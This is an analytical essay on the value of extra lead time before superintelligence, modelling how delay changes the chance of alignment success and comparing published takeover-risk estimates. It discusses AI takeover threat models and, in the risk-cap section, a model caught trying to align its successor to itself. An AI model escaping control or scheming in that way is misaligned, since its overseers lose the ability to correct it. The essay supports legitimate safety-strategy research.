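# How Much a Year of Lead Time Before Superintelligence Is Worth, Given the Chance That Alignment Succeeds

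## What lead time is and what it is meant to buy

Lead time is the time available for safety work before the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. Researchers do not yet know how to make sure that such a system would do what its developers intend, and more time would let them work on the problem. But during a delay, people die of diseases that a well-behaved superintelligence might cure, and dangers unrelated to AI continue. If only one developer waits, a less careful rival may build superintelligence first. A developer or government that could gain another year despite these drawbacks has to estimate how much that year is worth.

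The value of an extra year depends on the chance of alignment success, meaning that the first superintelligent systems do what their developers intend and humans do not irreversibly lose control. The year can add little if success is nearly certain without it, or if the problem is so hard that another year would bring no noticeable progress. Most of the numbers used to estimate this value are judgments or illustrative calibrations, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

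### Two kinds of lead

An extra year can come from an agreement under which everyone slows down. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Marsh sketches such a plan, with the United States and China as the main parties. Each side has to be confident that the other is not secretly training stronger models, so the plan depends on verification, such as through an international registry of AI chips. While the agreement holds, no party falls behind the others by waiting, and the delay can be long (the plan is also called "ten year takeoff").

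An extra year can also come from being ahead. Suppose a developer could reach superintelligence in month 18 and its closest rival in month 30. The developer can then take up to 12 months longer and still arrive no later than the rival. Spending lead means slowing or pausing capability work to do safety work, while letting rivals catch up. If the developer runs at full speed instead, it still arrives in month 18 and gains no extra time for safety work.

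Marsh describes a plan in which the US government builds a lead of at least a year and then "burns" it on alignment research done largely by AI systems. Building that lead may involve sabotaging rival projects, and China might escalate in response. If governments don't get involved, a company can use only whatever lead it has. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, roughly estimates the available time as ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures it, and two to nine months for a leading company on its own.

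A lead over rivals is harder to measure than a delay that applies to everyone. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's judgments that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan uses the catch-up time as the leader's maximum delay and applies this limit to every milestone on the way to the final system, because a rival could overtake at any level of capability. A developer therefore cannot fall two years behind schedule midway and plan to recover the time at the end.

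The developer should also save part of its lead for after the handoff, the point at which it lets AI systems manage further AI development and safety work. The post *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead. Under the plan, the company pauses near the handoff but doesn't use up its lead, because the AI systems will also need time to make their successors safe while competitors close in.

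### Why a year of work differs from a year of waiting

Safety work can improve a system, for example by removing a dangerous tendency. It can also tell people more about the system they have, through tests that make it less likely that a dangerous tendency goes unnoticed. These tests add assurance, which is the strength of the evidence that a system is aligned. A developer might skip tests that would take three months because it prefers to keep that time in reserve, but it then goes ahead with less assurance and a higher remaining probability of failure.

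Economists make a similar division between finding a problem and fixing it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that may turn out good or bad, where scaling up slowly gives people time to learn which it is. The paper then adds the possibility of repairing a bad technology, at a rate λ(*l*, *t*) that depends on the date *t* and the scale *l* at which the technology already operates. The rate never rises with scale, because harms are harder to mitigate once a technology is everywhere. Scaling up slowly therefore gives people longer to find out whether there is a problem and keeps the problem small while they look for a remedy.

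Both benefits depend on what people do with the time. One 2026 pacing proposal would pause frontier development and turn all of a laboratory's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) over to customers, leaving none for safety research. Outsiders could still do theoretical work, but ten years of such a pause might leave the laboratory not much better prepared than at the start.

Years of alignment research can be worth less if they come too early. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that many alignment experiments need an actual model, and that researchers who work long before the first superintelligence may choose the wrong architecture. Researchers closer to that point can be more confident that their methods will apply. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* adds that more capable AI systems can do more of the safety research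 themselves. If their help made research ten times as fast (a figure chosen only for illustration), one year with them would produce as much work as ten years without them, and the work would concern the right kind of system. A year spent on near-final systems can thus be worth more than ten idle years, and possibly more than ten years of earlier research. But near-final systems are also the most able to do harm while people study them.

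### Hazard and cumulative hazard

Comparing a month of danger here with a year of danger there requires a common unit. Hazard is the chance per month or year that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard, written *H*, is hazard added up over a period. Over a very short interval d*t* with hazard *h*, the chance of survival is 1 − *h* d*t*. Multiplying these chances together over the whole period gives a survival probability of e^(−*H*), so the probability of catastrophe is

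P = 1 − e^(−*H*).

With a hazard of 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if it hasn't already happened.

The formula can also be used to calculate the hazard from an estimated chance of survival. A worked example from the AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent over a takeoff at full speed. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts, and the group judges that it would last about a year and a half. The chance of survival is then 25 percent, so e^(−*H*) = 0.25, and *H* = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Spread evenly over 18 months, this comes to a hazard of about 0.077 a month. In reality, the hazard would hardly be even. Gan has it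 rise with capability, since a stronger model is better able to escape control.

Hazard is a convenient unit for safety research because research plausibly removes a fraction of the remaining danger. Halving the hazard throughout the takeoff lowers *H* from 1.386 to 0.693 and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 50 percent. A second halving lowers that chance to 29 percent, and a third to 16 percent. Equal proportional cuts in hazard therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe by different numbers of percentage points. Gan measures safety knowledge on this scale, so that each addition of ln 2 to the stock halves the hazard at a given capability and pace. Safety productivity can then be measured by how many months of research one halving takes.

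### State risk and step risk

State risk grows with the time spent in a situation. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody learns to deflect asteroids. Step risk comes from each advance, whatever its speed. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence, because the danger arises at the transition, however many years people took to reach it. The distinction appears to originate in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

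Gan applies the same division within takeoff. A model already in use creates state risk, because every further month of use gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model adds step risk, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties, and this risk depends on how far capability moves. Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A complete pause in capability work stops the step risk, but the state risk of existing models continues.

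A delay lowers the chance of catastrophe only if safety work offsets the state risk added by the extra time. Suppose, with no evidence for the split, that half of the cumulative hazard of 1.386 is state risk and half is step risk. Suppose also that the developer takes 30 months over the climb instead of 18, with every stage stretched in proportion, and learns nothing about safety in the meantime. The step part stays at 0.693, but the state part grows by two thirds, to 1.155. The total rises to 1.848, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 84 percent. Safety work would have to reduce the hazard by a quarter throughout just to bring that chance back to 75 percent. The break-even reduction would be 40 percent if all the danger were state risk, while any progress at all would be a gain if it were all step risk.

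A similar comparison applies to waiting before takeoff, with background risk in place of the risk from deployed models. Background risk is the danger to people or civilisation during the wait from causes other than the launch of superintelligence. Natural disasters contribute almost nothing to the risk of human extinction. McAleese uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural existential risks, which means a year of delay adds about 0.0001 percentage points of risk. He guesses, with great uncertainty, that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. War and other new technologies are far more serious background risks, and his conclusion depends on how large they are.

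According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's 2014 book judged the state risk of the pre-AI world to be low compared with the step risk of AI. The notes include an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers see a vast number of stars but no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so some stage between a bare planet and a spacefaring civilisation must be very hard to pass. If that stage lies in our future, something tends to stop civilisations at about our level. Runaway superintelligence is an unlikely cause, because it would probably spread visibly too, so the dangers that come before AI may be larger than they look. One participant replied that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising space. The hard stage may also be one we have already passed, such as the origin of life. The argument is a reason to take unknown background risks seriously, but it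 doesn't provide the annual rate of risk needed to decide about one more year.

### From whether to when

The case for waiting is older than the current debate about AI. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) should take priority over speed. A technologically mature civilisation could settle the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, and even if only biological humans lived there, each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people can realistically cause lasts for years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so on a view that adds up all future welfare without discounting it, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million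 years.

These figures imply that a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by about one part in a billion. The loss from waiting then hardly matters, but the delay must still lower the risk on balance, and the arithmetic above shows that an idle delay can raise it. This conclusion also depends on that ethical view. Bostrom noted in the same paper that someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will come to exist, has to weigh speed against safety, since present people may die of old age before the benefits arrive. For such a person, a year of delay does real harm, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the safety gain.

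Later work paid more attention to timing. McAleese observed in 2022 that most research had tried to predict when superintelligence would arrive, as though the date were fixed, and had seldom considered which date would be best. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) explicitly compares launch dates, rather than only comparing building superintelligence with never building it.

Valuing a year of lead time requires a curve that relates lead time to the chance that alignment succeeds. The curve's slope at the present position is how much another year would raise that chance, and published estimates give rough numbers for the curve. Waiting also has harms, and past some point they outweigh the gain from more delay. The gain depends on when in takeoff the extra time comes, and rivals limit how much of that time a developer can use. A developer may be able to get more lead time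 by accepting weaker assurance, and must then decide how much assurance to give up. All of these judgments depend on the pace of safety progress, which the developer will not know when it has to choose.

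## How the worth of a year changes with the starting chance of success

Suppose a strategist believes that one more year of safety work would halve the danger from superintelligence. This could mean at least three things: halving the probability of failure, the cumulative hazard or the odds of failure. Each gives a different curve relating lead time to the chance of success. The choice of curve makes almost no difference when success is already likely. When the chance of success is 1 percent, however, the year adds about fifty percentage points if it halves the probability of failure, but only about one if it halves the odds.

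Let *s* be the chance of alignment success without extra time, and *r* the yearly rate of safety progress. One halving a year, which corresponds to *r* = ln 2 (about 0.69), is a round figure used only to compare the curves. The formulas give the value of a year before subtracting the harms of waiting.

### Three ways to halve the danger

On the failure curve, each year of work removes the same fraction of whatever probability of failure remains. Failure starts at 1 − *s* and shrinks to (1 − *s*)e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. The chance of success therefore begins to rise at the rate

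*r*(1 − *s*).

Extra time is worth more when the chance of success is lower. A short delay is worth nine times as much to someone who puts that chance at 10 percent as to someone who puts it at 90 percent.

On the hazard curve, cumulative hazard shrinks at a steady rate instead. Since the chance of survival is e^(−*H*), a chance of success *s* corresponds to a cumulative hazard of *H* = ln(1/*s*). Halving *H* turns e^(−*H*) into e^(−*H*/2), which is the square root of *s*. For a short delay, *H* falls at the rate *rH*, and a small fall in *H* raises e^(−*H*) by e^(−*H*) times the size of the fall. Success therefore rises at the rate

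*r* · *s* · ln(1/*s*).

The factor ln(1/*s*) is the hazard that research can still reduce, and the factor *s* is the chance of surviving what remains. If *s* is tiny, research can remove a lot of hazard but the rest is still almost always fatal, while if *s* is close to 1, research has little hazard left to remove. The derivative of *s* ln(1/*s*) is ln(1/*s*) − 1, which equals zero at *s* = 1/e. A short delay is therefore worth most when the starting chance of success is about 37 percent.

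On the odds curve, each year multiplies the odds of success, *o* = *s*/(1 − *s*), by the same factor. Doubling the odds of success is the same as halving the odds of failure, and it turns *s* into 2*s*/(1 + *s*). To find the slope, write *s* = *o*/(1 + *o*). A small increase in *o* raises *s* by (1 − *s*)² times its size, and *o* grows at the rate *ro*, so success rises at the rate

*r* · *s*(1 − *s*).

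A year of lead time is worth most when the chance of success starts at 50 percent, and its worth falls off equally on both sides. Over time, the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

These peaks apply to a short delay. A whole year moves the chance of success some way along the curve, so the starting chance at which a year adds the most is a little lower. On the hazard curve, a full halving adds the most when the starting chance is 25 percent, which it raises to 50 percent. On the odds curve, it adds the most at 41 percent, which it raises to 59 percent.

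### What one year adds from different starting points

| Chance of success now | After halving the probability of failure | After halving the cumulative hazard | After halving the odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 55% | 31.6% | 18.2% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

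The columns agree at the bottom of the table because the three quantities are nearly equal when failure is unlikely. At a 1 percent chance of failure, the cumulative hazard and the odds of failure are also about 0.01, so halving one of them halves the others. But at a 99 percent chance of failure, the cumulative hazard is 4.6 and the odds of failure are 99 to 1. Halving those odds to 49.5 to 1 still leaves about a 98 percent chance of failure.

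If an optimist puts the chance of success at 90 percent, the year adds about five percentage points on every curve. The optimist therefore doesn't need to settle which curve is right, and would do better to ask whether a year removes half the danger or only a tenth. If a pessimist puts the chance at 1 percent, the year adds 49.5 points, 9 points or 1 point, depending on the curve. The pessimist's estimate of the year's worth depends more on the choice of curve than on any plausible correction to the starting chance.

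Who should want a delay most also depends on the curve. On the failure curve, people who expect disaster gain the most from waiting. On the odds curve, a short delay is worth no more to someone who puts the chance of success at 1 percent than to someone who puts it at 99 percent.

A low value for one year doesn't imply a low value for ten. With one halving a year, a 1 percent chance of success rises to 50 percent after about one year on the failure curve, 2.7 years on the hazard curve and 6.6 years on the odds curve. On the odds curve, the first year adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, and the chance of success reaches 91 percent after ten years. A pessimist can therefore consistently regard a company's twelve-month lead as nearly worthless and a ten-year international slowdown as extremely valuable. On the failure curve, each year adds half as much as the year before, so the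 first year is always worth the most.

### Who uses each curve

Bostrom uses the failure curve. In his basic timing model, the probability of catastrophe if launch is delayed by *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *p*₀ is the risk of launching now. He sets *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), where *g* is the share of the risk that a year of safety work removes, so *r* is ln 2 when *g* is 50 percent. He applies the formula to starting risks from 1 to 99 percent, although he says that some of these values may be unrealistically extreme. Under this formula, a year of work removes the same share of the risk whether the project starts out nearly certain to fail or nearly certain to succeed.

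Bostrom later drops the constant rate. In the revised model, progress is moderate until the final kind of system exists, very fast for some weeks or months after that, and then slower again. Since *r* now varies with time, the worth of a year depends on when it comes, but at any given moment the gain is still proportional to 1 − *s*.

Gan uses the hazard curve, with an added term for danger during the pause. If the developer resumes the same path afterwards, each month of a short pause raises the chance of survival by

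e^(−*H*)(*mA* − *w*).

Here *A* is the hazard still ahead, *m* is the safety knowledge that a month adds, and *w* is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start of takeoff all the hazard lies ahead, so *A* equals *H* and the expression becomes *m* · *s* · ln(1/*s*) − *s* · *w*, which is the slope of the hazard curve minus exposure. For given *m* and *w*, a pause does harm if *s* is high enough that ln(1/*s*) is below *w*/*m*.

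The hazard curve depends on lessons from today's models carrying over to later ones. Gan considers a case in which half of the safety knowledge loses its value by the end of takeoff. Research that halved the current model's hazard would then lower the final model's hazard by only 29 percent. The gain in the overall chance of survival would depend on how much of the danger comes late.

The odds curve appears in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment. Amber, an investor, asks Coral, a security expert, to help a company whose trading drones have no serious protection against fraud. Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable. Coral replies that effort tends to multiply the odds of success rather than add a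 fixed number of percentage points. Tactful advice might make success five times as likely, changing the odds against the company from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, but both round to a 0.0 percent chance of success.

Coral thinks that extra effort makes much more sense for a project that starts with a 15 percent chance of success. Multiplying its odds by five would raise that chance to 47 percent. On the failure curve, a comparable improvement would divide the probability of failure by five, raising even the hopeless company's chance of success to 80 percent. Anyone who finds that result absurd has a reason to reject the failure curve at very low chances of success.

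The dialogue supports the odds curve with an analogy to computer security but offers no data on how success rates respond to effort. The drone company is also a special case because its leader does not take security seriously, and Coral believes an adviser with little authority cannot make up for that. A strategist could accept that the company is doomed and still think a competent AI developer would gain a lot from another year.

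Yudkowsky later proposed that people who expect failure aim to increase the log odds of survival, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), rather than aim for survival itself, as *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains. Survival either happens or doesn't, but log odds can be any real number, so a person can make progress even when survival remains very unlikely. People who disagree about the overall risk may still agree that a piece of research doubles the odds.

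Log odds are a poor measure for deciding whether the benefits of a year of delay outweigh its harms. On a log-odds scale, doubling the odds of success from one in a million counts as much as doubling them from 1:2 to 1:1, which raises the probability from 33 to 50 percent. But the first doubling adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the chance of success, while the second adds 17. If people die because of the delay, a strategist has to convert log odds back into probability before weighing the gain against the lives lost.

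### Beliefs that lead to each curve

The failure curve fits a case in which alignment succeeds if researchers find one decisive idea before launch. If they have the same chance of finding it each month until they do, the probability that they still lack it falls exponentially. The curve also fits independent safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent failure. If each new safeguard catches half of the failures that get past the others, it halves the probability of failure.

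This argument weakens if researchers do not yet know where to look for a solution. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of teleportation. Current physics offers no way to attempt it, so a researcher might do best to study some field that could lead to a new theory, with little chance of success. Alignment may similarly require one insight to pose the problem correctly and another to solve it.

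Suppose that each of these insights has an even chance of being found per year of searching, and that the search for the second can start only once the first is found. The chance of having both is then 15 percent after one year, 40 percent after two and 62 percent after three. If only one insight were needed, the chances would be 50, 75 and 88 percent. Needing a second insight makes the first year worth much less, and makes the second year the most valuable.

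The hazard curve fits a project that succeeds only if it meets many independent requirements. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the developer has a 97 percent chance of meeting each. The chance of meeting all 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8 percent. If a year of work halves the chance of failing each requirement, from 3 to 1.5 percent, the overall chance of success rises to 22 percent, which is close to the square root of the starting value.

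That improvement depends on progress across the whole list. If the year's work improved only one of the 100 requirements, overall success would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Research may also be unable to reduce some dangers, such as a manager who ignores a clear warning. If the starting chance is 25 percent and safety work can reduce only half of the cumulative hazard, a year that halves this part raises success to 35 percent, whereas halving the whole hazard would raise it to 50 percent. Even eliminating the reducible part would raise success only to 50 percent.

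The three curves treat retries differently. If developers could make several independent attempts, each with a chance *q* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts fail would be (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is the failure curve with attempts in place of years. But a misaligned superintelligence may leave nobody able to try again.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Scientists can agree on a false theory until strong evidence shows that it is wrong. Astronomers placed the Earth at the centre of the universe for centuries, until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. In alignment, that evidence could be the catastrophe itself. They think a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to solve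 the problem, but even three hundred years without retries probably would not.

This argument implies a ceiling on what time alone can achieve. Suppose that theoretical work without decisive feedback could never raise the chance of success above 20 percent, and that the chance is now 10 percent. A year that halves the distance to the ceiling adds 5 points, whereas under the ordinary failure curve, a year would halve the chance of failure and add 45.

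*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first system able to take over. The second is that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before that. The paper accepts a version of the first claim, in which there is an eventual deadline but people may interact with AI a great deal beforehand. Tests on weaker systems can then act as partial retries. How far these tests raise the ceiling on the chance of success depends on whether the most dangerous failures show up in weaker systems at all.

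### Threshold curves

Time can also be worth nothing until a solution is near. Owen Cotton-Barratt has studied how to value work on problems of unknown difficulty. An essay in this line of work for the Global Priorities Project considers a task with an unpredictable part and a repetitive part that will certainly take 1,000 units of effort. The chance of finishing the task is therefore zero until at least 1,000 units of work have been done.

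Suppose alignment is such a task, and researchers have completed 800 units and add 100 a year. A one-year lead brings them to 900 and adds nothing to the chance of success. A three-year lead takes them past the minimum and gives them a further year in which they might succeed. The first year is therefore valuable only if others follow it. If they had already completed 950 units, the same one-year lead could raise the chance of success from zero to a good one.

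In the MIRI dialogue, Coral, a fictional expert on software security, expects a new system built to be secure to take at least two years longer to develop than a careless version, or 50 percent longer, whichever is less. Coral calls this a very optimistic lower bound. If it held for superintelligence and the careless version took more than two years, a twelve-month lead would be too short. However, the dialogue doesn't test the estimate on AI.

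Strategists rarely know where the threshold is, and their uncertainty smooths the step into a curve. Suppose that success requires a total amount of work *D*, and that the strategist's beliefs about *D* follow a logistic distribution, a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. If *μ* is its centre, *b* its spread and *x* the work completed by launch, the odds of success are

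e^((*x* − *μ*)/*b*).

On the odds curve, each extra unit of work multiplies the odds that alignment succeeds by the same factor. The curve can therefore describe a case in which alignment succeeds once the work passes a sharp threshold, but we don't know where that threshold is.

The wider this uncertainty is, the less another year raises the odds of success. For the odds to double every year, the middle half of the strategist's estimates for the threshold *D* must span only about 3.2 years of work. If the middle half spans 30 years, another year multiplies the odds by about 1.08. Starting from an even chance, that raises the probability of success to 51.8 percent, whereas doubling the odds would raise it to 66.7 percent. Someone who says that alignment might take five years or fifty therefore cannot easily also believe that one ordinary year doubles the odds.

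Someone with even less idea of the difficulty can start from a prior that favours no particular scale. According to *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, updating this prior on the effort already spent without success gives a Pareto distribution. If researchers have put in *x*₀ years of work, the chance that the problem remains unsolved after *t* more years at the same pace is

(*x*₀/(*x*₀ + *t*))^α,

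where α governs how quickly large difficulties become less likely. With α = 1 and ten years of work done, one more year gives a 9 percent chance of a solution, and ten more years give 50 percent. This is a failure curve whose rate of progress declines as effort accumulates, and long failure so far is itself evidence that the problem is hard.

### How to tell which curve a belief implies

A single estimate cannot show which of the three curves is right, because all three can fit it. Gan uses a judgment by the AI Futures Project that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and treats the regime as a 12-month pause. On that assumption, a year raises the chance of success from 25 to 60 percent. The failure curve fits this estimate if the year removes 47 percent of the probability of failure, the hazard curve if it removes 63 percent of the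 cumulative hazard, and the odds curve if it multiplies the odds of success by 4.5.

The fitted curves give different results for other starting chances of success. From 5 percent, the same year would raise the chance to 49 percent on the failure curve, 33 percent on the hazard curve and 19 percent on the odds curve. From 90 percent, it would raise the chance to 94.7, 96.2 and 97.6 percent respectively. To choose between the curves, a strategist can imagine learning that the problem is much harder than expected, estimate again what a year would add, and see which curve best fits both estimates. Starting from 90 percent is less useful for this test because the curves differ by only about three points, which is within the error of anyone's judgment.

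The curves also differ in whether the first or second extra year adds more. At a starting chance of 5 percent and one halving a year, the first year adds 47.5 percentage points on the failure curve and the second adds 24. The two years add 17 and then 25 points on the hazard curve, and 4.5 and then 8 on the odds curve. A failure curve with a constant rate therefore cannot represent the view that the second year would achieve more than the first. If the first year would achieve nothing, a threshold is a better description.

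The strategist should then ask where the starting probability comes from. In *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, Forethought imagines running many copies of present-day civilisation with slightly different starting conditions, and asks what fraction of the surviving futures flourish. It separates this fraction from a person's uncertainty about it, and uses the fraction to judge how much people can change the outcome. The same distinction applies to alignment. A 50 percent estimate can mean that alignment could go either way, or that the problem is either easy or nearly impossible and nobody knows which.

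Someone might think alignment is equally likely to have a 99 percent or a 1 percent chance of success. The average is 50 percent, but applying each curve to that average can give the wrong answer. Applying each curve to the easy and hard cases separately and then averaging gives 75 percent on the failure curve, 54.7 percent on the hazard curve and 50.7 percent on the odds curve. The failure curve gives the same result either way, because its gain is proportional to the probability of failure. On the odds curve, the year is now worth less than one point instead of nearly 17, because it adds only about half a point in the easy case and about one point in the hard case.

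A strategist who is unsure which curve is right can average the gains, weighting each by the probability of its curve. At a starting chance of 1 percent, someone who gives the failure curve a 10 percent probability and the odds curve 90 percent should expect a year to add about 5.8 percentage points. Nearly five of those points come from the failure curve. A pessimist's estimate of what a year is worth can therefore depend mostly on a curve they think is probably wrong. Before relying on that estimate, the pessimist needs a specific reason to think that one year's work could rescue a project that would otherwise almost certainly fail.

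## What strategists think a given amount of lead would buy

Few strategists have published a chance of success for more than one amount of lead time. The fullest figures come from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that he helped write. In both sets, the chance of success rises a lot with the first few months of lead and much less with each later year. But the plans with more lead also involve more researchers, more computing power and more cautious leaders, so only part of the gain comes from time.

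Most of the estimates concern AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Subtracting the risk of takeover from 100 percent gives only a rough chance of alignment success, because estimators may have different events in mind. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests early and late thresholds for takeover in a footnote. One early threshold is the point at which a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, and a late one is the death of more than a billion people. Someone using the early threshold will give a higher risk than someone who expects the same future but uses the late one.

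### Greenblatt's five plans

In October 2025, Greenblatt sorted possible futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies would give up to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Plan A has about ten years of lead, Plan B one to three years, Plan C two to nine months, and Plans D and E little or none. Under Plan D, a small team inside the company gets limited compute for safety work, while under Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He put the risk of takeover at 7 percent in Plan A and 75 percent in Plan E.

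Moving from Plan E to Plan A would therefore raise the chance of success from 25 to 93 percent. This averages 6.8 percentage points for each of the ten years, but the gain is very uneven. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Greenblatt's later estimates for two plans in the AI 2040 scenario, also called C and D. He put the risk at about 20 percent if the leading company spends some of its lead on safety (Plan C), and at 45 percent if companies race at nearly full speed (Plan D).

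If these figures also hold for his own plans, going from Plan E to Plan D removes 30 points of risk and takes almost no extra time. Going from D to C removes another 25 points and takes two to nine months. Going from C to A removes only 13 more points and takes over nine years, or less than one and a half points a year.

The gain from C to A is the least certain of these, because it comes from comparing estimates made for different scenarios. *AI 2040* gives its authors' individual estimates of the risk under its version of Plan A, which range from 19 to 30 percent, well above the 7 percent Greenblatt had given his own version nine months earlier. The large gains near the bottom of the scale fit Greenblatt's advice to work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence.

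### The plans in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* describes several ways the United States could respond to advanced AI and recommends one, Plan A. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out if the government or the companies attempted it from early 2029. His figures, which Hamamoto reproduces, are medians over better and worse ways of carrying out each plan. He measures takeoff from the automated coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI capable of taking over. The last two columns below are calculated from his estimates.

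| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover | Gain over the row above | Gain per added year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | | |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 15 points | 150 points |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 5 points | 12.5 points |
| B: sabotage China's projects | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 5 points | 3 to 10 points |
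| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 22 points | 5.5 to 7 points |

The figure of 150 points per year comes from dividing a gain of 15 points by a difference of about five weeks. It can't be taken literally, because a probability cannot rise by 150 points, and it is imprecise, because both takeoff lengths are rounded. Even so, the jump is far too steep to fit the same curve as the rest of the table. The odds of success double between D and C, then grow another 3.9 times over almost five years, or by about a third each year.

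This is more likely to be because companies behave differently under the two plans than because the first weeks of a pause are extraordinarily productive. Under Plan D, companies may spend as little as 1 percent of their resources on safety. In the story that illustrates Plan C, they tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their compute on safety and still stay ahead of China. A company could make most of that change without a five-week slowdown.

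From Plan D to Plan A, the chance of success rises by 47 percentage points and takeoff becomes five years longer, an average gain of 9.4 points per added year. But superintelligence arrives about nine years later in the Plan A story than in the Plan D story, in 2040 instead of early 2031, so the average gain is only about five points per year of delay. Those nine years include time before takeoff reaches its most capable systems, when safety work may be less useful.

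Lifland also estimated the chance of a great future, which requires more than avoiding AI takeover, at 10 percent in Plan D and 42 percent in Plan A. Among futures without a takeover, the share that turn out great rises from 40 to 58 percent, so Plan A also seems to help with other dangers, such as a president or chief executive using aligned AI to seize power.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover if developers race (Plan D) range from 10 percent, given by the group's executive director Daniel Kokotajlo, to Greenblatt's 55 percent. With a slowdown (Plan A), the estimates range from 70 to 81 percent. The slowdown would therefore raise the chance by at least 60 percentage points by Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 by Greenblatt's.

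Kokotajlo and Greenblatt differ much less on the gain from a short lead. Kokotajlo puts the risk in Plan C at roughly 70 percent, 20 points lower than in Plan D, and Greenblatt puts it at about 20 percent, 25 points lower. Moving from D to C multiplies the odds of success by 3.9 on Kokotajlo's estimates and by 3.3 on Greenblatt's. On the failure curve, the same step would remove 22 percent of the probability of failure for Kokotajlo and 56 percent for Greenblatt. The odds curve fits both men better here, but two people are too few to establish it, and they may have pictured Plan C differently.

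### From 75 to 40 percent

A month after *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project published the example that Gan uses. In it, a cap on each company's risk cuts the chance of takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The example's 18-month takeoff runs from the automated coder to an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group said it was highly uncertain and that the numbers were illustrative.

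The group didn't state how much longer takeoff would last under the cap. It calculated that three leading companies could each take on an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month, but that rounded figure is too coarse to show how much time the cap would add. At exactly 1 percent a month each, the companies would reach a combined risk of 40 percent after about 17 months, slightly sooner than the full-speed takeoff would end. At about 0.6 percent, which also rounds to 1 percent, they would reach it after 30 months.

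In the same post, the group estimates that regulation within the United States could add at most about a year. Gan assumes the cap would add a full year, which would make the gain 35 points for that year, but if it added only six months, the same 35 points would come from those six months.

Besides slowing companies down, the cap gives them reasons to act more safely. A company that caught its model trying to align the next model to itself would have a reason to withdraw the model it caught and wait for a remedy, and to choose safer designs that cost more to run. Some of these measures take time, but others mainly take money or a willingness to act on a warning.

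Lifland gives a broadly similar policy, Plan C+ in his table, a 55 percent risk of takeover. Domestic regulation therefore lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in July's comparison and 35 in August's example. Lifland took a median over many ways of regulating, whereas the example assumes a system of risk caps that works. The two also end takeoff at different milestones, which may be why full speed takes a year in one and 18 months in the other. A strategist who uses the 35-point figure is also assuming that the assessors are competent and that companies cannot pressure them into understating the risk.

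### Why the proposed delay is ten years

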